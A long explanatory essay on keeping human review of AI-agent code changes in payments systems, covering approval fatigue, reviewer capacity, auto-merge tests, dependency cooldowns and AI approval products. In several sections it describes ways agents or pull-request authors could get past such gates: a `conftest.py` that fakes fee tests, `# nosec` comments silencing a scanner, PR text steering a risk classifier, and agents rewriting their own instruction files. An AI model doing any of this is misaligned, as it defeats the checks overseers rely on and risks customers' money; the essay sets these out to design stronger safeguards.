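Some of the most discouraging figures on human oversight come from approving permission prompts, a different task from reading a diff. Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

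To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had an outside company run a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The share of testers who refused the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

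The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automated check by default. But the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

A pull request arrives when the work is finished, and the reviewer can choose when to read it, run the tests and open the contract. A permission prompt covers a single step and interrupts someone who wants the task to continue, often dozens of times a day. Claude Code's users seem to respond to this difference, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. A plan is closer to a diff because it describes a whole piece of work, although people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

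Diffs are harder to review in one respect. Anyone who read the prompt in the trial could see the dangerous command, but the fault in the retry depends on something the bank may have done before the second request. The automated check might not catch that fault either. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so its 89% doesn't measure how many wrong fees it would catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

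The effect of repetition is more likely to carry over to code review. Someone approving their fortieth small pull request of the day is in much the same position as a tester facing the fiftieth prompt, which is a good reason to limit how many reviews each person does in a day.

### How much one reviewer can read in a day

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company where the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025.

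| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The company came to have 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. As far as comments indicate careful reading, each reviewer read about as many pull requests carefully as before, and most of the extra ones were approved quickly.

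The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. The company makes customer-support software, and its engineers may read payment code more carefully than the average change.

For a payments team, a rough estimate of daily capacity is:

reviews per day = minutes available ÷ (fixed minutes per change + lines ÷ lines per minute)

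Suppose an engineer can spend two hours a day on reviews. That is fairly generous, since *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) found that 84% of the research software engineers it surveyed spent no more than five hours a week reviewing code. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines, which take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. With another 20 minutes for the intended effect and the outside check, the engineer can complete three reviews a day (120 ÷ 40). At the same reading speed, a reviewer following GitHub's ten-minute routine could read only about 33 of those 66 lines, even if they spent all ten minutes reading.

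Four such engineers can do 12 reviews a day. If payout code needs two approvals, that is enough for six changes. If the agents open ten changes a day and everyone keeps reading properly, the queue grows by four every working day. After four weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is more than 13 days' work.

In practice, the reviewers are more likely to speed up. Ten changes need 20 reviews, so eight hours of combined time leaves 24 minutes for each. If the reviewers still spend 20 minutes on the intended effect and the outside check, they have four minutes left for 66 lines. That is about 1,000 lines an hour, five times the recommended maximum. If they drop those checks instead, they can read every line at a sensible pace, but they won't look up what the bank does after a timeout, and they will probably miss the faulty retry.

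The estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes one reading is enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no such increase, though agent-labelled changes at their company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

More automation may also mean less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. For developers the study calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so they already got less review than others before they had agents.

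A payments team can protect its reviewers by limiting how many ag. pull requests can wait for them at once. If they can review six changes a day, a limit of 12 keeps the wait to about two days. When the queue is full, the agents stop opening changes to money code until somebody has read the ones already there. The company loses some of the speed it wanted from agents, and idle agents may frustrate managers. Training more reviewers would raise the limit, but only slowly. It is quicker to take changes that can't affect a payment out of the queue, provided the team can reliably identify them.

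## Deciding which changes may merge automatically

If a payments team's reviewers can finish only six changes a day, they should not use any of those reviews on a corrected typo on a help page. But low-risk changes like this are hard to identify reliably. Length doesn't help, because editing a single line of billing code can be riskier than rewriting many pages of documentation, as PagerDuty, which sells software for managing outages, points out.

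*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions that a change must meet before an AI may approve it at Ona, which sells tools for coding agents. They include a limit of 1,000 lines and a ban on database migrations, but none mentions billing. An edit that raises a fee rate from 1.5% to 15% could meet all six, though a person at Ona would still have to click the merge button.

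A trivial change should therefore mean one that can't affect a payment or the rules for merging, however long it is. This definition can include correcting spelling across 3,000 lines of the help pages, but it excludes deleting one zero from a fee rate.

### Five tests

A change may merge without a person only if it passes all of these:

1. It can't reach money code. An edited file may sit far from the payments folder and still be part of the payout job. A program can list every file that money code loads, directly or through other files, and refuse changes to any of them. Somebody has to add the data that money code reads, such as a currency table, because an analysis of the code may miss it.
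2. A deterministic check, one that always gives the same answer for the same input, can confirm what kind of change it is. If an agent calls its change "formatting only", a script can run the company's formatter on the old files and compare the result with the agent's version, byte for byte. The agent's own label doesn't count, and neither does a second model's opinion.
3. The company can undo it completely. Restoring the old code doesn't bring back a deleted column or a payout.
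4. It touches only files on an approved list. A list of forbidden files is weaker, because nobody will have added the folder that an agent created this morning.
5. It doesn't alter the gate itself, including the approved list and the scripts that apply these tests.

A person reviews any change that doesn't clearly pass, such as a pull request that mixes 40 help pages with one settings file, one that contains a type of file the scripts don't recognise, or one where a check crashes. The tests have to run again after every push, since an agent can add a commit to a change that has already passed.

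### Verdicts by class of change

In this table, "automatic" means that changes in the class may merge without human review if they pass the five tests. The last column gives an exception to each verdict, either a dangerous change in a class that is usually safe or a safe change in a class that people should review.

| Class | Verdict | Reason | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and comments | Automatic | They don't run | A guide tells customers' programmers to send amounts in dollars when the system expects cents |
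| Formatting | Automatic | A formatter can reproduce the change exactly | Trimming spaces from a fixed-width payment file makes the bank reject it |
| Added tests | Automatic, except tests of money code | The existing tests still run | A new set-up file replaces the fee function in every test |
| Changed or deleted tests | Person | A weaker test hides faults | Turning a skipped test back on |
| Interface text and styling | Automatic, except prices, fees and terms | Most wording can't move money | A style rule hides the fee at checkout |
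| Generated code | Automatic if a fresh run gives the same output | The input is what needs review | A compromised generator gives the same bad output every time |
| Dependency updates | Person if the program handles money; otherwise automatic after a wait | A package usually has all the access of the program that loads it | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait |
| Refactoring | Person, except renames that a tool can repeat | Tests can't prove that behaviour is unchanged | Renaming a private variable in a help-page script |
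| Feature flags and configuration | Person | A setting can change amounts immediately | The colour of a banner |
| Database changes | Person | Restoring old code doesn't restore data | A new, empty table that nothing uses yet |
| Build files | Person | They decide what customers get, and may read secrets | A spelling correction in a log message |
| Urgent security fixes | Person, immediately | A hurried fix can break payments | A blog on its own server that handles no payments |

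#### Text, formatting and tests

Comments don't run, but some tools read them. In Python, adding the comment `# nosec` to a line makes the security scanner Bandit ignore that line, which can switch off part of a required check. A script can confirm that a change affects only comments by removing the comments from both versions and comparing the rest, but it should also reject any new comment that gives a tool an instruction.

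Changes to staff instructions should stay off the list approved for automatic merging. If staff follow a mistaken instruction to resend every payout that timed out, they will manually pay some sellers twice.

Adding a file to a test folder can weaken the tests already there. The Python test tool pytest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` and applies it to the tests in that folder. An agent could add one that replaces the real fee function with a stand-in, and every fee test would pass without running the real code. The approved list should therefore cover new test files but not shared set-up files such as `conftest.py`.

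The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent re-enable a skipped test by itself but requires a person's agreement to skip one. If re-enabling a test was a mistake, the build fails and someone can easily skip the test again. Skipping a test is riskier because a bug can then move toward production while the checks still pass.

#### What customers see

Changing "1.5% fee" to "1% fee" on a web page moves no money, but sellers may hold the company to the lower figure. A script can reject new text that contains digits, currency signs or percentage signs. It should also reject changes to placeholders, since replacing `{net_amount}` with `{gross_amount}` would lead sellers to expect more than they will receive. These rules would miss the words "no fee", so it's safer to keep all prices, fees and terms in separate files with a human owner.

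Styling changes need similar care on checkout and payout pages, where one line can hide the fee before a customer pays or make the cancel button's text white on a white background. Those pages should stay off the approved list, and so should shared style sheets, because they affect every page that loads them. Styling for the rest of the site can stay on the list.

#### Generated code and refactoring

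Some companies generate the code that calls a service from a formal description of that service. Reading thousands of generated lines is a poor use of a reviewer's time, so a person can review changes to the description while an automated check reruns the same version of the generator and compares the output. This works only if the generator is trustworthy. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of one such tool in August, all with valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how a package was built. Provenance doesn't show that a package is safe, so a person needs to approve each new version of the generator.

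Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Suppose a payout job builds its idempotency keys from its name, as in `nightly-payouts-8841`, and an agent renames the job `daily-payouts`. If a payout times out before the deployment and the company retries it afterwards, the bank receives a key it has never seen and may pay the seller again. The change passes the second test because a renaming tool would produce the same diff, but it fails the first because it touches money code.

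#### Settings, databases and build files

Someone can reverse a setting in seconds, but that doesn't reverse the payments that went out in the meantime. Database changes have the same problem, and some also cause trouble while they are running. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the ordinary command for adding an index blocks writes to the table until it finishes. Adding an index can't change a balance, but on a large table of payouts it could stop the company from recording payments for several minutes.

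Build files can change what a company ships even when the source code is sound. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers abused the release workflows of Ethersphere, an open-source project, to distribute versions of its software that stole the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) traces the releases to compromised maintainer accounts. Any account that can edit a release workflow could be used in a similar way, so changes to build files need human review even though most are routine.

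### Dependency updates

Updating a library usually changes one line in a dependency list and a few in a lock file. The diff shows a new version number and perhaps a checksum, but not the code that changed inside the package. If an attacker has taken over the library maintainer's account, that code may be malicious. It can run when the company installs the package or later, inside the company's own program. The tests will probably pass because the library still does its normal job.

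In September 2025, an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up a login for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* puts their combined downloads at more than 2 billion a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded it, so a payment could go to the attacker. The malicious versions were available for about two hours.

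Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes two short-lived attacks. In August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx were available for four or five hours, long enough to steal passwords and keys from thousands of developers. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a library that programs use to send web requests, and added a hidden dependency containing malware to both of its release branches within 39 minutes. npm removed the infected versions within hours.

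A human reviewer looking at the version number would have been unlikely to spot any of these. Such updates also arrive in bulk. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes twenty of them waiting on a Monday morning and says that "nobody reviews the seventeenth one as carefully as the first."

#### Waiting before adopting a new version

Because people usually discover these attacks quickly, a company can avoid most of them with a cooldown, which means waiting until a version has been public for a few days before adopting it. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. GitHub draws a similar conclusion from 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. Neither review can include attacks that nobody has found, so both probably overstate the benefit.

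Some malware lasts much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another package, indexed-btree, had been downloaded millions of times before its removal. Its malicious code ran with the program rather than during installation, so blocking installation scripts wouldn't have stopped it either.

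Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people install the new version first and get hacked. The objection has some force, because if everyone waited a week, there would be fewer early victims to report an attack. But security researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, and they can find malware in a package without using it in a live system. A payments company that adopted new versions early to help everyone else would be risking its customers' money.

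GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for Dependabot, its tool for opening update pull requests. Datadog Security Labs judges that even one day would have blocked the malicious axios versions, but recommends a week. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) also favours a week and reports very little friction for developers. A week is a sensible choice for code that handles money, since ordinary updates are rarely pressing. In Dependabot, this configuration sets it for a Python project:

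```yaml
version: 2
updates:
  - package-ecosystem: "pip"
    directory: "/"
    schedule:
      interval: "daily"
    cooldown:
      default-days: 7
```

GitHub's *dependabot options reference* also describes separate waiting periods for major, minor and patch releases, and an `exclude` list of packages that skip the wait. The `exclude` list deserves as much suspicion as a bypass list.

Renovate, another update tool, has an equivalent setting:

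```json
{
  "minimumReleaseAge": "7 days",
  "automerge": false
}
```

For code that doesn't handle money, a team can turn on Renovate's `automerge` and limit it to minor or patch updates. This limit helps against accidental breakage but not against an attacker, who chooses the version number. The malicious bee-js release was numbered 13.3.0, which looks like a minor update.

The wait has several gaps:

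- It covers only the updates that the tool proposes. A coding agent that installs a package itself can pick up a version published ten minutes earlier. The package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, needs its own limit, and Nesbitt lists one for all the main JavaScript and Python installers.
- An update can bring in further packages. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* warns that these may not have gone through its check, and recommends setting the wait in the package manager as well.
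- Renovate's *Security Presets*, ready-made settings with a three-day wait, don't enforce it for some types of update, including replacements, rollbacks and lock file maintenance. Renovate puts a warning in those pull requests, which nobody will read if they merge automatically.
- For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the tagged commit. Nesbitt's example is a tag from 100 days ago that its maintainer released only yesterday, which passes a seven-day wait.

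For a program that handles money, a person should still approve the update after the wait. Even a new version with no malicious code can change amounts, for example by rounding differently, and replaying past payments may show differences that somebody has to interpret. For a separate help site with no access to payment systems, a week's wait and passing tests are enough to merge an update automatically.

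#### When waiting is the greater risk

A security fix shows attackers where the flaw is. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, the software behind many websites, released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders take over a site. *Ninety minutes* (Jong, 2026) reports that the first attacks came about 90 minutes after the release and three hours after the fix appeared in the public code. *wp2shell Aftermath* (Wordfence, 2026) notes that WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. That was right for a company blog on its own server, because the worst likely result of a faulty update was a broken blog.

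Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the earliest attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language common on web servers, came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Mass activity began soon after the fixes came out, so a seven-day wait before applying them would have left servers exposed when that activity began.

Both tools avoid this problem by exempting security updates from the wait by default. Before relying on such an exemption, teams had to weigh the two risks against each other. In runatlantis' *chore(renovate): set minimumReleaseAge for 5 days* (2024), the maintainers of an open-source project considered a ten-day wait but settled on five days because they worried about missing security fixes.

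The exemption also has a weakness. Nesbitt explains that for security updates, Dependabot sets the package managers' own waiting periods to zero in pnpm and Yarn, which are both used for JavaScript, so any other new package that arrives with the fix could be only minutes old. An attacker would need some luck to exploit this, but the risk is a good reason for a person to check every changed line in the lock file before a security update merges into a payments system.

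That reading doesn't have to take long. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the PHP release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether it had taken effect. Skipping a ten-minute approval would have saved them very little time, much less than having an up-to-date list of what runs on each server.

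A payments team can keep one reviewer on call for security fixes. If attackers can reach the flaw and are using it, the reviewer checks the lock file, runs the payment tests and approves within the hour. Otherwise, the fix can wait for the full set of tests.

### What a review is worth

The value of having a person read a change depends on how likely it is to contain a defect that the tests missed, how likely the reader is to notice, and how much the defect would cost:

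value of review = P(defect) × P(reader catches it) × loss

Suppose a review takes 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour, so it costs $50. Suppose also that 0.5% of changes contain a defect and that reviewers catch 40% of those defects. The expected value of a review is then 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.2% of the loss a defect would cause, so review is worth its cost when that loss exceeds $50 ÷ 0.002 = $25,000. If the loss would be $1 million, the review is worth $2,000.

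These inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. If a deterministic check cuts the share of changes with a defect to 0.05%, review is worth its cost only when a defect would cost more than $250,000. That is why a change outside money code doesn't need a reviewer once the check confirms it only affects formatting. If the defect rate stays at its original value but hurried reviewers catch 10% of defects instead of 40%, the threshold rises to $100,000. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* found that people had approved over half of the changes in one repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those reviews were probably worth less than they cost. The same arithmetic supports moving reviewers' time from changes where a defect would cost little to those where it would cost a lot.

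#### Rare, very large losses

The formula uses the average loss, which a company can't easily estimate from its own history. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 defects cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $50 million. The average is about $51,000, so a review is worth $102 and pays for itself. But if the company looks only at its last 200 defects, there is an 82% chance (0.999 to the power of 200) that none of them cost $50 million. In that case, it will estimate the average loss at $1,000 and the value of a review at $2, and conclude that reviews aren't worth the money.

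Collecting more defect history improves the estimate only slowly. At a defect rate of 0.5%, a team that merges 50 changes a week would need about 15 years, or 40,000 changes, to record 200 defects. It's better to estimate the largest possible loss from the system itself, by working out how much the code could pay out before something stopped it. An estimate based on Knight's earlier errors would have put the maximum under $10 million, but nothing limited what its router could lose.

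An average gain also matters only if the company survives to collect it. A business with $20 million in reserves can't make up for a $50 million loss with the savings from thousands of skipped reviews.

#### Many small changes together

Small losses from separate changes can add up. Suppose a company lets a change merge automatically if a replay shows that no fee moves by more than one cent. At two million payouts a month, a one-cent mistake on each payout costs $20,000 a month. If the company expects to find the mistake within a month, the loss is below the $25,000 threshold, so review doesn't seem worthwhile. But ten such changes in the same direction would cost $200,000 a month, even though each one followed the rule.

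The replay missed this because it compared each version with the one just before it. Comparing each version with the last one a person approved would show the full ten cents. The company can also set a limit on the combined effect, after which a person has to read everything merged since the last approval.

Agents make another kind of accumulation more likely, because one agent may repeat the same misunderstanding of a currency rule in fifty changes. Fifty engineers would misunderstand the rule in different ways, if at all. The agent's defects are therefore not independent, and the company can't reliably estimate the cost of all fifty from the cost of one.

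### Whether billing needs a special rule

Keeping people in charge of payment code is common advice. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, says a person should review AI-written code for possible attacks before it merges if it touches payments. Isaac Kabuika disagrees in the June 2026 essay *Let the Agent Merge* (also posted as "Prove Alignment, Then Let the Agent Merge"), arguing that billing needs no exemption from automatic merging once somebody has defined it well enough.

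Kabuika believes the fragile part of building software is now knowing what the company wants, rather than writing the code. Billing seems dangerous because it is full of exceptions, promises to customers and odd old decisions, and no one can write all of that down in one sitting. Kabuika therefore recommends making the product smaller, starting with "baby-billing v1, then v2, then v3."

Version one might charge a single fee in a single currency, with no refunds. Before an agent starts, people would decide what changes, what must stay the same, what happens to existing customers and what happens when something fails. They would also decide what to log, what to test, how to roll back and what would make them stop the release. The agent would then write the code and tests, review its own work, and merge when its confidence is high. People would define the product, review the architecture and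 decide how much risk to accept, but they wouldn't read every diff.

Much of this is right. A sentence in the original task on how to round exact halves would probably have prevented the rounding fault. Defining small pieces thoroughly would help any payments team, including one that keeps human review.

But a clear definition doesn't guarantee correct code. The requirement "Late payouts go through without staff, and each seller gets the money once" is very clear, but the retry code paid sellers twice. Compound's bug was a single wrong comparison in code for a rule that people could state easily.

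It is also hard to know when a definition is complete. Kabuika concedes that each step from idea to code adds assumptions, that agents build on those assumptions without questioning them, and that a tiny diff in a vague area can be dangerous. Asking an AI to challenge the definition, as Kabuika suggests, will expose some gaps, but it won't reveal a promise that a salesperson made to one large customer by phone. A person reading the diff may not know about the promise either, but someone who has handled that customer's invoices might.

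Later versions have to handle transactions made under earlier ones. When version three adds refunds, it has to refund fees that customers paid under version one, at the old rate and with the old rounding. Most companies that would use this method already have years of such transactions, so they can't start with a small first version.

The proposal also lets the agent decide when it has proved enough. An agent that has misunderstood the rule can misunderstand its own tests in the same way and still be confident. Lago's *removing humans from the loop has become a status symbol* describes a stricter practice at the company, which makes billing software. Ambiguity, impact and reversibility, rather than the model's confidence, determine how far an agent may go. Lago's agents can take a task to a draft pull request with passing tests, and a developer does the final review and the merge. One company's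 choice doesn't prove that the alternative fails, but Lago works with billing rules every day and hasn't concluded that specifying them is enough.

A company could in principle use its own record of defects to decide which changes may merge automatically. Using the earlier figures, a $50 review of code that could lose $1 million is no longer worth its cost when fewer than one change in 8,000 has such a defect. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a company would need about 24,000 changes in a row without such a defect. A team that merges 50 changes a week would need more than nine years. At Stripe's 1,300 a week, it would take less than five months, if all the changes were comparable and every defect came to light promptly. A very large company might therefore be able to justify automatic merging for some kinds of billing change well before a small one could.

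A small company could allow automatic merging sooner by limiting the possible loss. Suppose it runs a promotion that gives new sellers a credit, and separate code stops the promotion's payments once they total $10,000. With the same defect and catch rates, reviewing a change to the promotion is worth at most $20, which is less than the review costs. The company could reasonably let an agent merge changes to the promotion's rules, as a written exception to the first of the five tests. A person would still need to approve changes to the code that enforces the $10,000 limit.

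## How automatic approval is built, and what companies report

A system that merges corrections to help pages without a person must first pick them out from other pull requests. A script can do this from the file paths, or a language model can judge how risky each change looks. GitHub and Anthropic now offer products that do one or both and can also approve the changes. Several companies have published results from their own systems. The results look good for websites and developer tools, but none cover payment code, which Vercel, Stripe and the Claude Code team still leave to people.

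### Fixed rules and risk classifiers

A fixed rule can send every change to `/payouts/` to the payments team, however harmless the agent's description sounds. But the rule covers only the file paths somebody listed, so it might miss a fee rate in a file called `constants.py`.

A risk classifier is a model that reads the change itself. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses Google's Gemini to label each pull request HIGH or LOW risk. Gemini receives the diff, title and description. It must quote lines of the diff as evidence and give its reasons before it chooses a label, so that the choice is based on the code rather than the title. It should label a change HIGH if it affects payments, data integrity, security, logins or infrastructure, and a person then reviews that change. Each assessment costs about five cents.

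How an approval system handles uncertain cases matters a great deal for code that handles money. If Gemini fails or returns an invalid answer, Vercel sends the change to a person. But if Gemini finds no evidence of risk, the change is labeled LOW. An edit that raises a fee from 0.015 to 0.15 may show very little evidence of risk, especially if nothing nearby mentions a fee. GitLab is more cautious when a rule depends on a security scan. According to GitLab's *merge request approval policies*, if a project hasn't set up the scan, GitLab can't evaluate the rule and requires the approvals.

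#### What a 7% miss rate means

Vercel's classifier marked 93% of data-integrity changes as HIGH. Out of 100 such changes, it would label the other 7 LOW, and they could merge unread unless a fixed rule stopped them. Suppose a team merges 50 of these changes a week and, as in the earlier example, 0.5% contain a defect that the tests miss. The expected number of unread defects is:

2,600 changes a year × 0.07 × 0.005 = 0.9 a year

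One a year seems tolerable for a dashboard, but it may not be for payouts. The estimate also assumes the classifier misses changes at random, when it will tend to miss the ones that look harmless. Human reviewers and test writers are likely to overlook the same faults.

A classifier does better alongside fixed rules. Suppose a list of paths covers 90 of every 100 changes to money code, and the classifier catches 93% of whatever it sees:

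| What sends a change to a person | Money-code changes merged unread, per 100 |
|---|---|
| The path list only | 10 |
| The classifier only | 7 |
| Either one | 0.7 |
| The path list, unless the classifier labels the change LOW | 16.3 |

The 0.7 is the 10 changes outside the list multiplied by the 7% that the classifier misses. It is probably too low, because a file that nobody recognised as money code may not look like money code to a model either. In the last row, the classifier can overrule the list, so an average of 6.3 of the 90 listed changes would lose their reviewer. Adding the 10 unlisted changes, which never had a reviewer, gives 16.3.

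GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a planned feature that avoids this problem. Fixed rules for sensitive subjects will set a minimum risk level that the model's score can't lower. GitLab plans to run the assessment only once, when a merge request opens or leaves draft, so an agent could add a riskier commit afterwards. A payments team would need it to run again after every push.

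#### Text that misleads the classifier

Whoever writes a pull request can put instructions to the model in the text that the classifier reads. Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and tests the classifier against three kinds of attack at every deployment. It also cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

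Vercel describes the worst case as one low-risk change getting an automatic approval. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled LOW. Vercel's better protection is two fixed rules that the model can't affect: a person always reviews changes to paths with code owners and changes to 100 or more files.

### Copilot approvals

Since September 2026, a public preview has let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, approve pull requests. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't count toward the merge requirements, but a hurried human reviewer who sees it beside the diff may rely on it.

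Copilot's approvals are off by default, according to GitHub. Administrators can allow them for a whole organisation or for particular repositories, and can limit Copilot to certain file paths. Once allowed, Copilot's approval counts toward the required number. A new commit cancels it, as it would a person's, and someone then has to ask Copilot for another review.

An organisation's administrator could turn on Copilot's approvals everywhere to speed up work on the website and accidentally include the payments repository. Requiring a human code owner's approval would still block the merge there, but the payments team should also turn Copilot's approvals off in its own repository or limit them to the help pages.

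### Claude Approvals

Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a suite of agents for reviews, fixes and approvals. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward pushes fixes for failing checks and review comments, and Claude Approvals determines who still has to approve. The last two are in beta. A company that uses all three and also has Claude write its code could have one model doing every job up to the merge.

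The company writes its policy in a file called `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule lists file paths, the number of people who must approve (called seats), and whether Claude may approve, only comment, or block. A rule can also depend on facts about the pull request, such as its length, or on a classifier's output. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the product reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

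In observe mode, Claude reports what the policy would decide but approves nothing. This is a sensible way to start, but ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (roughly, "observe mode doesn't mean no side effects"), warns that adding the policy file can stop automatic code reviews. This happens when the policy covers every file in a pull request and no matching rule mentions Code Review. The observe-mode check also usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass.

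#### How a change can still merge unseen

Anthropic lists several ways for a pull request to merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The company never made the Claude Approvals check a required check in GitHub, so a failing result blocks nothing.
- The policy requires one seat. A human author with write access can fill it without approving anything. With zero seats, an agent's change can merge when no person has seen it at all.
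- GitHub's own rules require one approval, and Claude's counts.
- A rule lets Claude approve but doesn't require a code review first. Claude can then approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

Mawer (2026) adds in *Claude Approvals* that the first starter policy in Anthropic's set-up guide is too loose. Once Claude's review passes, that policy needs only one person, who can be the author. The product always requires a person for changes to some files, including the policy itself and the owners file, but not for changes to `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.mcp.json` or anything in `.github/`. These control what agents do and which tests run. Under the starter policy, an engineer could have an agent rewrite its own instructions without anyone else having to look at the change.

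Anthropic's documentation also warns that text written by a pull request's author can steer a classifier's answer and so reduce the review the pull request needs. Mawer's remedy is to let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly adding a reviewer wastes a few minutes, while wrongly removing one may let a faulty payout go out.

#### A sample policy for a payments repository

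This policy follows Mawer's rule and uses the folders from the earlier owners file:

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "People approve money code. Claude only comments."
    paths: ["payouts/**", "tax/**", "jobs/**", "migrations/**",
            "config/**", "tests/money/**", "requirements.txt"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

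  - purpose: "People approve the files that define the gate."
    paths: [".github/**", "ci/**", "policy/**", ".claude/**",
            "**/AGENTS.md", "**/CLAUDE.md", "**/.mcp.json"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "Claude may approve help pages."
    paths: ["docs/help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 0 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

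  - purpose: "Add people if a help page may promise something about money."
    paths: ["docs/help/**"]
    if: money-promise = yes
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

The team would have to write the `money-promise` classifier itself. Its name and the form of the condition are illustrative, so the team should check the syntax against Anthropic's current reference. If an agent added "no fee" to a help page, a script looking for digits and percentage signs would miss it. If the classifier flags the promise, the last rule applies because it is stricter, and two people have to approve the change. The company is no worse off than without a classifier if the promise goes undetected.

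The classifier can't reduce the number of people required for code that handles money, because the first two rules don't use its answer. Those rules require two people, one of whom can be the change's author if the author is human. The separate GitHub rule requiring two approvals from the payments team for `/payouts/` should stay in force.

The owners file should also assign `.claude/` to the people who own the gate, since anyone who can merge a policy file can turn the product on. The file needs a line for `/docs/help/` with no owner, or GitHub will still require an engineer's approval. The tests must remain required checks in GitHub, because a Claude Approvals condition can't read their results.

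### What companies report

Many projects merge agents' changes unread without any such system. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The companies below, by contrast, decided which changes could skip human review.

| Company | What the code does | Who classifies a change | In doubt | Merged with no human approval | Reported outcome |
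|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Marketing site, documentation, sign-up, dashboards | A model, plus two fixed rules | Invalid answers go to a person; no evidence of risk means LOW | 58% | No reverts in 671 merges |
| Ona (Stark) | Tools for coding agents | An agent applying six written criteria | A person reviews | No figure; a person always clicks merge | Time from opening to merging fell 74%; no revert figures |
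| Intercom | Customer-service software | A group of specialised AI reviewers | A person can review; large changes must be split | 19% | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Claude Code team (Wang) | A coding agent | A model, plus paths that always need a person | Open findings block the merge | No figure | Share of merges reverted fell by more than 40% |
| Stripe | Payment processing | People review agents' changes | A person reviews | None reported | No figure |

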